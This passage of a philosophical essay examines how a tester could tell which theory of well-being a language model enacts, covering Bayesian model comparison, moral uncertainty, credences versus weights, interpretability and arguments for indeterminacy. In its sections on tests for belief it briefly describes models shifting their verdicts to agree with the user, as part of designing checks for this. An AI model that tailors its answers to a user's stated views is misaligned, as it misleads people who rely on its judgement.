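The second condition is that the mixture successfully predicts answers in contexts that were not used to fit it. In *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2015) likewise hold that a useful model's fitted parameters should generalize over time and predict future observations. The tester should hold back whole contexts, because if she held back only a few questions from each, a switching model could learn each context's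 theory from the remaining questions. For example, she could fit the mixture to advice columns, school essays and emails to friends, and then use it to predict the answers in video scripts and letters to a doctor.

| Account of the model | What the tester estimates | Prediction for a new context |
|---|---|---|
| One theory | The amount of noise | The same theory |
| Weighted sum of three theories | Two ratios between weights, and noise | The same weights |
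| Random selection from three theories | Two probabilities, and noise | The same probabilities |
| Switching by a stated rule | The amount of noise | The theory that the rule assigns |
| Switching with no rule | A theory for each context, and noise | None |

Switching without a rule always fails this condition, because nothing in the earlier contexts determines which theory applies in a new one. To test for switching, researchers have to state in advance what selects the theory, for example that the model is a hedonist when the user is upset and a preference theorist otherwise. The wildfire analysis included such a rule, since color determined which of the two functions applied.

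The third condition is a penalty for flexibility. Scheibehenne and colleagues use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one account divided by their probability under another. If an account has adjustable parameters, the probability of the data under it is an average over all the values those parameters could take. An account that could have fitted many results therefore gives each of them a low probability.

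Suppose hedonism and a preference theory disagree on 40 requests, and a model gives the hedonist answer every time. If the model never makes mistakes, hedonism gives this result a probability of 1. Random selection can fit it perfectly too, with π = 1. But if every value of π was equally plausible beforehand, its average probability for the result is

∫₀¹ π⁴⁰ dπ = 1/41

The Bayes factor is therefore 41 in favor of hedonism, even though both accounts fit perfectly at their best settings. Scheibehenne and colleagues got a similar factor, 40, when they simulated 80 choices by someone who always used one strategy. When the simulated person used a second strategy for 16 of the 80 choices, the Bayes factor was 19 in favor of the toolbox. Replacing half of all choices with guesses reduced the factor of 40 to 4. An even mixture of the two strategies with the same amount of guessing gave a factor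 of only 8 in favor of the toolbox, which rose to 84 when the number of choices doubled.

Harrison and Rutström did not penalize prospect theory for its extra parameters, because they saw no reason to think smaller models are better. Testing predictions in new contexts avoids much of this dispute, since extra parameters then count against a theory only if they make its predictions worse. The Bayes factor is still useful when there are too few contexts to hold any back for testing, although it depends on which parameter values the tester considered plausible beforehand.

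Last, the mixture must beat a baseline that uses no theory of well-being. A Bayes factor shows only which of two accounts is better, and both may be poor. Scheibehenne and colleagues compared their toolbox with an account on which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The toolbox did better for 16 of 20 people in one group and 19 of 20 in another. The researchers point out that the experiment had rewarded people for using the strategies in the toolbox, so this was not a very hard test.

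For a language model, a similar baseline would predict that the model repeats the verdict it gave on the most similarly worded earlier request. Another would use only surface features, such as the number of cheerful words in each option and which option came first. If either baseline predicts new verdicts as well as a mixture of hedonism and preference theory does, even precisely estimated weights for the mixture are not evidence that the model follows those theories.

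The mixture should also allow for answers that follow no theory. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI systems that embodied different ethical principles, and sorted them into four groups by their choices. The largest group (47%) showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Similarly, a tester could add a component that picks options at random. Without it, the fitting procedure has to divide a model's guesses among hedonism, preference theory and the objective list, and may report weights for theories that the model never used.

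## Whether a fitted number is a weight or a credence

Suppose a tester fits a weighted sum of theories to a model's verdicts about well-being, with 0.6 on hedonism and 0.4 on a preference theory, and the sum then predicts the model's verdicts in new contexts. The model may be a pluralist that treats both pleasure and satisfied desires as good for people and gives pleasure one and a half times the weight. Or it may treat only one of them as good, without being sure which, and have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that hedonism is true.

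Suppose two people advise the man with the telephone directory. Pia, a pluralist, is certain that he gets some good from the copying he longs to do. Uma thinks there is a 60% chance that hedonism is true, in which case the copying does him no good, and a 40% chance that a preference theory is true, in which case only getting what he wants does him good. They disagree about what is good for him, but they may give him the same advice.

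Someone can also be unsure whether pluralism itself is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Abel, who doesn't know whether value lies in pleasure, in artistic and scientific accomplishment, or in both.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

A person is morally uncertain if she could know every relevant fact and still not know what she ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can be uncertain about their own good in the same way. Their default rule for such cases is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The rule averages this over the theories, weighted by how likely each one is to be true:

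V(*x*) = Σ *p*_i *k*_i *u*_i(*x*)

Here *p*_i is the credence in theory *i*, *u*_i(*x*) is the score that theory gives option *x*, and *k*_i is the theory's scale, which sets how much one of its points matters compared with a point on another theory.

The main argument for the rule is that it treats uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty. People who haven't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, even though the answer is already fixed. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat uncertainty about hedonism differently.

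They also describe Charlie, who firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to an objective-list theory. Nozick's experience machine would make his life slightly more pleasant but deprive him of real friendship and achievement. They think plugging in would be too risky for him, and the rule can give the same answer. Suppose Charlie gives hedonism 80% credence and the objective-list theory 20%. If he plugged in, he would gain 1 point according to hedonism and lose 50 according to the objective-list theory. The expected value of plugging in is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50, or −9.2, so under the rule he should refuse. A tester who saw only his refusal might take him for an objective-list theorist.

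The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that people need to take this kind of uncertainty into account. He imagines Bob, who could stop at a gallery on his way home but knows he won't enjoy its beautiful art. Bob thinks it unlikely, though possible, that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a visit would take time Bob could spend more pleasantly. If he had two equally long and tiring routes home and only one passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one. Whether a model's verdicts follow the rule matters more to a tester than who is right about Bob.

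### Why verdicts reveal only the products

Even if a model follows the rule perfectly, its verdicts don't reveal its credences. Suppose a third adviser, Owen, gives hedonism a credence of 0.3 and the preference theory 0.7, but thinks far more is at stake if hedonism is true. His scales are 3.5 for hedonism and 1 for the preference theory, while Uma's are both 1. The table shows how the three advisers rate three plans for the man's evenings.

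| Plan | Hedonist score | Preference score | Pia | Uma | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance every evening | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Copy every evening | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Divide the evenings | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12.25 |

Uma multiplies the hedonist score by 0.6 and the preference score by 0.4. Owen multiplies them by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, and his totals are always 1.75 times hers, so they rank any set of plans in the same order, even though Uma thinks hedonism is probably true and Owen thinks it is probably false.

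Asking each adviser the same question many times wouldn't help. If the noise in Owen's choices is also 1.75 times the noise in Uma's, he will choose each plan exactly as often as she does.

Almost any credence could produce this advice. If *p* is the credence in hedonism and the preference theory has a scale of 1, a ratio of 1.5 requires hedonism to have a scale of 1.5(1 − *p*)/*p*. An adviser who is 1% sure of hedonism would have to give it a scale of 148.5, and one who is 99% sure would have to give it a scale of about 0.015. With three theories, the verdicts can at best determine two ratios, but the tester needs two independent credences and two relative scales.

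Decision theorists face the same problem with beliefs about ordinary facts. Suppose someone is equally happy with a ticket that gives her an umbrella if it rains and one that gives her an umbrella if it stays dry. She may think rain is 50% likely and the umbrella is equally useful either way, or she may think rain is 10% likely and the umbrella is worth nine times as much in the rain. In the second case her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of the prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, warn that if we simply drop the assumption that utilities are state-independent, a person's preferences leave her probabilities and utilities extremely underdetermined.

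The assumption is harmless for bets on the digits of π, since a dollar is worth the same whatever the digit is, but not for theories of well-being, which disagree about how much an evening's dancing is worth. A tester also can't offer a cash bet on hedonism, because nobody could establish who had won.

### Comparing value across theories

A tester who knew the scales could work out the credences, but philosophers disagree about whether such scales exist. A standard argument against them is that a theory's ranking of options, including gambles between options, determines its scores only up to the choice of unit and zero point. It may therefore make no sense to say that a point of pleasure on hedonism matters more than a point of satisfied desire on a preference theory.

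One response is to set the scales by a rule. Ted Lockhart, for example, proposes giving every theory the same score for its best option and the same score for its worst, which he compares to giving each voter an equal vote. In the dancing example, both theories' scores already run from 0 to 10, so the scales would be equal and the credence in hedonism would be 0.6.

MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because more may be at stake on some theories than on others. They imagine a man, Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. He could reasonably think that he saw less value in the world at each step. But if every theory has equal stakes, each loss makes the remaining goods matter more, until he gives up the last one and all the value disappears at once.

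MacAskill and colleagues think that one theory can be an "amplified" version of another, with the same ranking of options but more at stake throughout. The difference may show in which emotions are fitting when someone changes her mind, or in how she should act while uncertain. The second clue is circular for someone testing a model, because inferring the stakes from the model's choices requires already knowing its credences. MacAskill and colleagues concede that they don't know which of several differences between theories determines how the theories compare.

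They suggest spreading credence over versions of a theory with different scales. That lets someone apply the rule without knowing the correct scale, but it makes the tester's problem worse. For example, a credence of 0.2 in a hedonism with a scale of 1 and a credence of 0.1 in one with a scale of 4 give a total weight of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, the same as Uma gets from a single version.

Abel's beliefs suggest another way to find the scales. He is unsure whether pleasure and accomplishment are both valuable, but he is sure how much of one would make up for losing some of the other if both were. He uses that trade-off to compare the theory that only pleasure is valuable with the theory that only accomplishment is. A tester could ask a model how much satisfied desire would make up for losing a unit of pleasure if both were good in themselves. If the answer were 3.5 units, a fitted ratio of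 1.5 would imply odds of 1.5 to 3.5 on hedonism, which is a credence of 0.3. If the answer were one unit, the credence would be 0.6.

This method assumes that the model gives no credence to pluralism itself. If the fitted ratio equals the trade-off, the model might give all its credence to pluralism, or equal credence to hedonism and the preference theory. The model might also deny that any trade-off exists. MacAskill and colleagues describe another woman, Beth, who is certain that if pleasure and accomplishment are both valuable, nobody can weigh one against the other. They see nothing unreasonable in her concluding that the separate theories can't be compared either.

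### Following the most likely theory

An uncertain agent can follow whichever theory she thinks most likely, a rule called My Favorite Theory, instead of averaging over theories. A model that used this rule with a credence of 0.6 in hedonism would answer yes about the old poet's letters and no about the directory every time, as a convinced hedonist would. It would give the same answers with a credence of 0.51 or 0.99, so a fitted weight of 1 on hedonism is not evidence that the model is certain.

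Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's revised version of the rule could reveal some of the uncertainty. If the favorite theory is indifferent, the rule is to follow the next most likely theory that isn't. In the clerk's case, hedonism and the preference theory are both indifferent between the courses, while an objective-list theory like Hooker's favors mathematics. A hedonist with even 1% credence in the objective-list theory would therefore choose mathematics, while one certain of hedonism would answer "neither". Answering "mathematics" would show that the model had some credence in the objective-list theory, but not how much. A pluralist could also answer "mathematics", however little weight she gave to understanding.

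My Favorite Theory also depends on how the agent divides up the theories. Suppose a model gives hedonism a credence of 0.4 and preference theories 0.6, so it tells the man to copy his directory. It then splits preference theories into actual-preference and informed-preference versions and gives each 0.3. Hedonism is now its favorite theory, so it tells him not to copy, although it is no more confident in hedonism than before. MacAskill and colleagues consider this kind of instability a fundamental problem for the rule. A tester might mistake the resulting change in advice for a change of theory between contexts.

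### Tests for belief

Beliefs should respond to arguments. Suppose Pia and Uma both read a new argument that getting what you want is good for you even when you don't enjoy it. Pia already accepts the conclusion, so she has no reason to change her weights. But the conclusion contradicts hedonism, in which Uma has a credence of 0.6. If she thinks such a convincing argument is four times as likely to exist if hedonism is false as if it is true, her odds on hedonism fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and her credence falls to 0.27. The copying plan now scores 7.3 for her and the divided plan 7, so she switches to recommending the copying plan, while Pia still tells the man to divide his evenings.

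A language model can show the same change because it is agreeing with the user. If a user argues against hedonism, the model may treat the argument as a request to give up hedonism. The tester can check for this by presenting strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, and sometimes adding that the user finds the argument unconvincing. A belief should respond more to the quality of the argument than to the user's opinion of it. A failure to respond is also ambiguous, because the famous arguments were probably in the model's training data and its answers may already reflect them. The tester therefore needs new arguments, which are hard to write.

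Someone who is unsure which theory is true should also want to find out. Suppose an oracle could tell the advisers the answer before the man chose his plan. Without the answer, Uma recommends dividing the evenings, for an expected 7 points. With it, she would recommend dancing if hedonism is true and copying if the preference theory is, for 10 points either way, so the answer is worth 3 points to her. Pia has nothing to learn from it, because she is already certain that both goods count.

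A tester could let a model request such a finding before it gives its advice, with the request using up some of the man's evenings. Models may ask for information out of trained caution, so the tester should make the same offer in the case of the user who wonders whether to call an old friend. All the theories recommend calling him, so an uncertain adviser should request the finding in the directory case and decline it in the friend's case. A pluralist might also request it if she is unsure how much each good counts. A request would therefore be evidence of uncertainty about values, though not necessarily about which single theory is true. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, since no such oracle exists.

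A credence in hedonism also shouldn't depend on who is asking. A tester could describe the same life to a model twice, once as a user who says she is a hedonist and once as a user who says she is not. If the fitted number changes, the model may be agreeing with the user or adapting its answer to what she wants to know. The tester can state the standard in the question, as with the old poet's doctor and biographer, and ask some factual questions too, because models also change their answers to those with the writing task. Some dependence is reasonable, because an expert's stated view about well-being may be evidence. But passing this test doesn't favor a credence over a weight, because a pluralist's weights shouldn't depend on who is asking either.

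None of these tests separates Uma from Owen. The argument divides both their odds by four, and both change their advice at the same point. The oracle would raise Owen's expected total from 12.25 to 17.5, so he, like Uma, would give up as much as 30% of the points he expected with its help. The tests could show that a model is uncertain, but not whether its credence in hedonism is 0.6 or 0.3.

### Credences that change with the situation

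In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that an AI system should adjust its moral credences to its circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. A utilitarian favors the insulin if the blockade will last, while a deontological rule about rescuing people in immediate danger favors the patient. The robot has too little time and computing power to forecast reliably how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil think it should rely less on utilitarianism when it assesses the left room.

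The calculation starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, it multiplies the 0.6 by a reliability factor of 0.1 to get 0.06, and leaves the 0.4 alone. It then rescales both numbers to sum to 1, which gives credences of about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology. For the right room, where both theories' assessments are reliable, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

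When credences differ between options, the robot can reject an option that ranks higher under every theory. Szabo and Modgil show this by replacing deontology with a theory that has rules for some cases and uses a calculation of consequences for the rest.

| | Saving the insulin | Saving the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Score on the rules-first theory | 4 | 3 |
| Total with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
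| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total with adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The rules-first theory uses a rule to score saving the patient, while every other score comes from an unreliable calculation. The credence in the rules-first theory therefore rises for that option alone. As a result, the robot saves the patient even though both theories favor the insulin.

Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account, each department at Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison seems weak because different people applied to different departments, while the robot is comparing two options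 at the same moment. Utilitarianism also can't be more likely to be true of one room than of the other.

A simpler treatment would keep the credences fixed and have the robot discount its forecast. If the robot isn't sure that the blockade will last, the expected benefit of saving the insulin is smaller under any theory on which consequences matter. This can't produce the odd result, because if saving the insulin is still better under every theory after the discount, it is also better under any average with fixed credences.

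The adjusted numbers make more sense as measures of how far to trust each theory's assessment of an option than as beliefs about which theory is true. Szabo and Modgil mostly use credences to represent the share of people who endorse a theory, and a robot can give a group's view less influence without believing anything about ethics. The two also don't claim that their adjustment rules describe how people reason or how agents should reason, and leave both questions to future work.

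A language model's fitted weight on hedonism might be 0.7 when it comforts people and 0.3 when it helps them plan. The weights may differ because users in distress describe their feelings in detail but say little about their long-term wishes, so the model can estimate pleasure better than desire satisfaction. If so, the weights should converge when the tester fully describes both the feelings and the wishes. If they don't, the numbers are hard to interpret as credences in a single claim, because a person who was 70% sure of hedonism in a hospital and 30% sure in an office, without having learned anything relevant in between, would seem to have no settled belief about it.

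### Doubts about a model's confidence

Uma and Owen give the same advice, but anyone could tell them apart by asking how likely they think hedonism is to be true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether researchers can learn a language model's credences by asking it or by any other method. They describe three common methods. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or look at the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a statement is true.

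These methods could give three different numbers for hedonism. A model might state a confidence of 13% because it has read that 13% of philosophers accept the theory. It might also endorse hedonism in 70 of 100 conversations and give "True" a probability of 55%. The 70 endorsements could reflect a credence of 0.7, but a model that picked a theory at random each time would produce the same count.

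Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute credences to models, they mean more than the probabilities of words. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about which word comes next. Many also want models to report their own uncertainty honestly, and recognize that a model could give well-calibrated answers by imitating a well-calibrated person. A model's answers are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true. For theories of well-being, researchers can't even check calibration, because there is no agreed list of correct answers.

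Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to measure them.

One reply is to define credences, as economists often do, as whatever probabilities best explain an agent's choices. We could then assign credences to a model without deciding whether it has a mind. But choices determine only the products of credences and scales, so Uma's 0.6 and Owen's 0.3 would describe the same advice equally well.

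In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) offers a reply that can also use evidence from a system's internal states. He proposes broader versions of belief and desire that do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Similarly, a researcher could look for a state in a language model that works as a probability for hedonism and leave open whether the model is really confident. Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. A model could therefore have a stable credence in hedonism that is inactive in some conversations.

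Finding that the model represents the claim that hedonism is true wouldn't be enough to show that it has a credence in that claim. As Chalmers notes, a system can represent a claim because it believes it, wants it to be true or is merely supposing it. A model that writes a speech for a hedonist has to represent hedonism as true for the length of the speech. A credence should stay the same during such a task and change when the model is given a strong new argument.

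A test of a model's internals might even distinguish Uma from Owen. Changing the model's credence in hedonism should change both its verdicts about the man's evenings and the confidence it reports, but changing the scale should change only the verdicts.

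## What would show that there is no fact of the matter

Uma and Owen give the man with the telephone directory the same advice, so a tester can tell them apart only by learning what they believe or by examining what produces their verdicts. If a tester did all this with a language model, and hedonism and a preference theory still fitted it equally well, there might be no correct answer to the question of which theory the model enacts. That is a much stronger conclusion than "nobody knows yet", and a few contradictory verdicts wouldn't establish it.

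### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who claims that there is no fact about a model's theory of well-being could mean several things:

- Missing evidence: the model enacts one theory, but the evidence so far doesn't reveal which.
- Separate contexts: the model enacts a definite theory in each context, but none as a whole.
- Vague weights: the model counts certain goods, but their relative weight has no exact value within some range.
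- Indeterminacy: incompatible theories would fit the model equally well even if the tester had all possible evidence, so none of them is the correct one.
- No pattern: no theory predicts the model's verdicts better than a plain record of its past verdicts does.

There may be a fact about which theory a model enacts even when we lack the evidence to identify it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. If a model has only advised people to call old friends, its answers fit all three theories, but a few questions about the directory might settle the matter.

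A model might always answer as a hedonist when comforting people and as a preference theorist when helping them plan. In that case, there is a fact about which theory is enacted, but it applies to each context and not to the model as a whole. Chalmers compares verdicts that depend on the prompt to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also argues that we talk to an entity tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the model itself. On that view, asking which theory the model enacts is like asking which theory a family holds, since its members may agree but don't have to.

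The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that even a conversation is a single thing. Some versions of GPT-5 send different messages in one conversation to different internal models, and Congdon expects that a conversation would stay coherent even if two companies' models alternated word by word. If he is right, a tester should check whether a model applies one theory throughout a conversation instead of assuming it.

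Even when a model's weights on theories of well-being are vague, there are still many facts about how it ranks options. Suppose its weight on hedonism lies somewhere between 0.55 and 0.65 but has no exact value, and the rest is on a preference theory. Dancing every evening scores 10 on hedonism and 0 on the preference theory, copying every evening scores 0 and 10, and dividing the evenings scores 6 on both. The total is then between 5.5 and 6.5 for dancing, between 3.5 and 4.5 for copying, and 6 for dividing the evenings. There is no fact about whether the model ranks dancing above dividing the evenings, but it definitely ranks both above copying.

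The last two claims are nearly opposites, because at least two theories predict a model's verdicts well if its theory is indeterminate, but no theory does if the verdicts have no pattern.

### The argument for indeterminacy

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's dispositions and their internal causes fix which theory of well-being it enacts.
2. Incompatible theories fit those dispositions and causes equally well.
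3. Nothing else could decide between the theories.

If all three are true, there is no fact about which of these theories the model enacts. Asking more questions can't settle the matter, because the model's dispositions already include the answers it would give to requests nobody will ever make.

The first premise follows from the three standards for enacting a theory, since matching and tracking concern dispositions and causation concerns what produces them. But history may also matter. Chalmers describes theories on which an internal state represents whatever it correlated with while the system was evolving or learning, so two identical models with different training could represent different things. A supporter of the argument can add the training history to the first premise and ask whether rival theories still fit equally well.

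The philosopher Donald Davidson defended something like the third premise for people. *AI Wellbeing* quotes him as saying that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means or believes "is all there is to learn". On this view, no further fact, hidden from every possible interpreter, could make one interpretation correct.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. W. V. Quine argued for a similar claim about language in 1960. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same as", and she could keep any of the three readings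 by translating that phrase to suit it. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, with no fact about which was right.

Saul Kripke found a related argument about rules in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. But perhaps you have been following a different rule, "quaddition", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Your past sums fit both rules. Kripke argues that your dispositions to answer don't settle which rule you were following either, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and people are disposed to make mistakes with others. Someone who follows addition imperfectly could therefore have the same dispositions as someone who follows a stranger rule perfectly.

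A tester could invent a rival to hedonism, "bent hedonism", which agrees with hedonism about every life whose description is short enough for the model to process but treats pleasure as bad in any life with a longer description. The two theories conflict only on requests that the model can't answer, so its answers can't show which one it follows. Even when the descriptions are short enough, the model may depart from hedonism about some complicated lives. A tester can then say either that it is a hedonist that makes mistakes or that it correctly follows a theory with exceptions.

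Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general version of this problem. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores its options, and a planner *p*, which turns the scores into behavior. If π is everything the agent would do in every situation, the two fit its behavior when

*p*(*R*) = π

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because the planner can ignore the scores and output π. The table adapts this argument to a model that always judges the more pleasant option better, and so prefers dancing to copying.

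| Theory of well-being | Dancing | Copying | How the model uses the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 10 | 0 | Recommends the higher score |
| Reverse hedonism: pain is good and pleasure is bad | −10 | 0 | Recommends the lower score |
| Nothing is good or bad for anyone | 0 | 0 | Ignores them and follows a list of verdicts |
| Whatever the model recommends is best | 1 | 0 | Recommends the higher score |

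All four accounts fit every verdict that the model would ever give. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rely on simplicity to select the right one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could output it. By this measure, the accounts in the last two rows are among the simplest that could fit, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior. Reverse hedonism is about as simple as hedonism, since it changes only two signs. These results are partly informal and assume a reasonable programming language.

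### How many rivals survive

Interpreters of people have always relied on more than simplicity. Davidson and David Lewis both thought that an interpreter should treat the other person as mostly reasonable, an idea called the principle of charity. This principle rules out reverse hedonism, the interpretation that the model thinks pain is good for people and tries to recommend whatever is worst for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" and say that observation alone can't justify them. They also point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions.

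Interpreting a language model charitably rules out silly theories of well-being, but it can't settle whether the model enacts hedonism, a preference theory or an objective-list theory, because reasonable people hold each of these.

Lewis also suggested that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Other things being equal, an interpreter should prefer theories about natural properties. The interpreter should then prefer addition to quaddition, and hedonism to bent hedonism, because a life doesn't change when its description becomes too long for a model to read. The result about short programs doesn't refute this, because Lewis could require that the programming language have basic words only for natural properties. Still, it is hard to see how naturalness could decide the main question. Pleasure might be a more natural property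 than having one's desires satisfied, but there is no agreed way to measure naturalness, and a model could enact a theory based on the less natural property.

Internal evidence is more promising. In 1974 Lewis imagined starting with complete knowledge of a man called Karl as a physical system, including his brain, and using it to "solve for the rest", that is, his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter had only behavior to work from. In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter starts from a system's algorithm, weights and activations. Researchers can have nearly all of this information about a model, though nobody has as much about a person.

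Such evidence could settle many disputes that a model's verdicts leave open. It could show whether a model favors the directory because of how much the man wants to copy it or because the model overestimates how much he will enjoy copying it. It could also show whether a model adds up scores from several theories or selects one theory at random.

Interpreters still need charity even when they have internal evidence, however. Suppose researchers find a score inside the model that rises with enjoyment, and the model always recommends the option with the highest score. A defender of reverse hedonism can say that the score measures how bad each option is and that the model chooses the worst one. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. Chalmers reports a widespread view that theories based on how a system uses a state leave many indeterminacies, and that theories based on the information a state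 carries work poorly for abstract concepts, so philosophers increasingly combine them. In this case, the information the score carries would show that it is about enjoyment, but only how the model uses the score could show whether the model treats enjoyment as good.

Some philosophers also doubt that we are describing internal states when we attribute beliefs. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that a person can have a belief in the everyday sense without having the internal state that some cognitive scientists call a belief, and can have the internal state without the everyday belief. If the same is true of models, finding a variable for pleasure would help to show that a model meets the causal standard for hedonism, but might not settle whether the model holds hedonism in the everyday sense.

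*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why attributing beliefs to language models is harder than attributing them to animals. We can guess that a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from how it behaves around an unattended plate. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything, so we have to infer both its goals and its beliefs from its behavior. The paper adds that many similar attributions might make the same predictions in the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. But these attributions differ only slightly. If there were no fact about whether friendship counts 1.3 or 1.4 times as much as pleasure, how much weight the model gives friendship would be vague, but the model would still clearly not be a hedonist.

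The second premise is much less plausible for theories that disagree about what is good for people, once a tester interprets the model charitably and uses internal evidence. Hedonism and a preference theory imply opposite verdicts about the directory. A tester could always save hedonism by claiming that the model mistakes wanting for enjoying, but the tester can check that claim against internal evidence.

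The premise is more plausible for theories that agree about what is good but disagree about why. Two people may count only pleasure as good, one because it feels good and the other because it fulfils human nature, and give the same advice. A person's explanation might at least reveal her reasons. But a model may give either explanation depending on how the question is worded, with nothing inside it that corresponds to one more than the other. In that case, it could be a fact that the model treats only pleasure as good for people, with no fact about why.

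### Interpretationism and useful patterns

According to interpretationism, a view influenced by Quine, Davidson and Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* For them, a good explanation is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not arisen. For example, saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is simple, but explaining the fall by gravity lets us predict much more about how apples behave.

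Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was later executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. It is unlikely to have appeared in the training data with that meaning, so it is hard to claim that the model was merely passing on someone else's words. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism should treat such cases as evidence that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have proved it.

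The same standard excludes two of the rival accounts of the model that prefers dancing. "Whatever the model recommends is best" fits all its verdicts, but a tester can't use it to predict a new one. The account that relies on a list of verdicts fails for the same reason. But if two theories explain the verdicts equally well, an interpretationist has no further fact to decide between them. Interpretationism therefore makes it easier to attribute a theory of well-being to a model, and also easier to accept that there may be no fact about which theory it has.

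Many philosophers reject interpretationism because they think belief requires more than the right behavior. Chalmers offers a compromise, which Congdon quotes. A system has a "quasi-belief" if an appropriate interpreter could treat its behavior as expressing that belief, whether or not the system really believes anything. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of an apartment. The definition doesn't specify what to do if two appropriate interpretations disagree, so it doesn't resolve the indeterminacy.

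Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are of limited use if one prompt can reverse them, as when a user tells a model to play a villain. This is a good reason not to attribute a theory to the model from one conversation, but a weaker reason to deny that it has one, because an actor who plays a villain doesn't change her mind about right and wrong. The tester needs to find out whether the model's verdicts return to normal when the role ends, and whether they stay the same across prompts that don't assign it a role.

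Dennett defended interpretation by arguing that a useful pattern is real enough. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains that he took his measure of usefulness from information theory. On this measure, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than the "bit map", which lists every detail. For example, in the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid of cells, a shape called a glider appears to travel across the grid. The glider is only cells switching on and off, but anyone who recognizes it can predict what will happen without calculating every cell.

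For verdicts about well-being, the bit map is a plain record of past answers. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of them with yes. Recording the answers takes 1,000 bits. A tester could instead write down a theory and then correct the answers that it gets wrong. If the theory takes 200 bits to state and is right a proportion *q* of the time, the total is about

200 + 1,000 × *H*(*q*), where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

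A theory that is right 90% of the time needs about 669 bits, which is fewer than the record needs. One that is right 55% of the time needs about 1,193, so the tester should keep the record instead. The theory has to be right at least 76% of the time to be worth stating. With 10,000 questions, it has to be right only about 58% of the time, because the 200 bits are a smaller share of the total.

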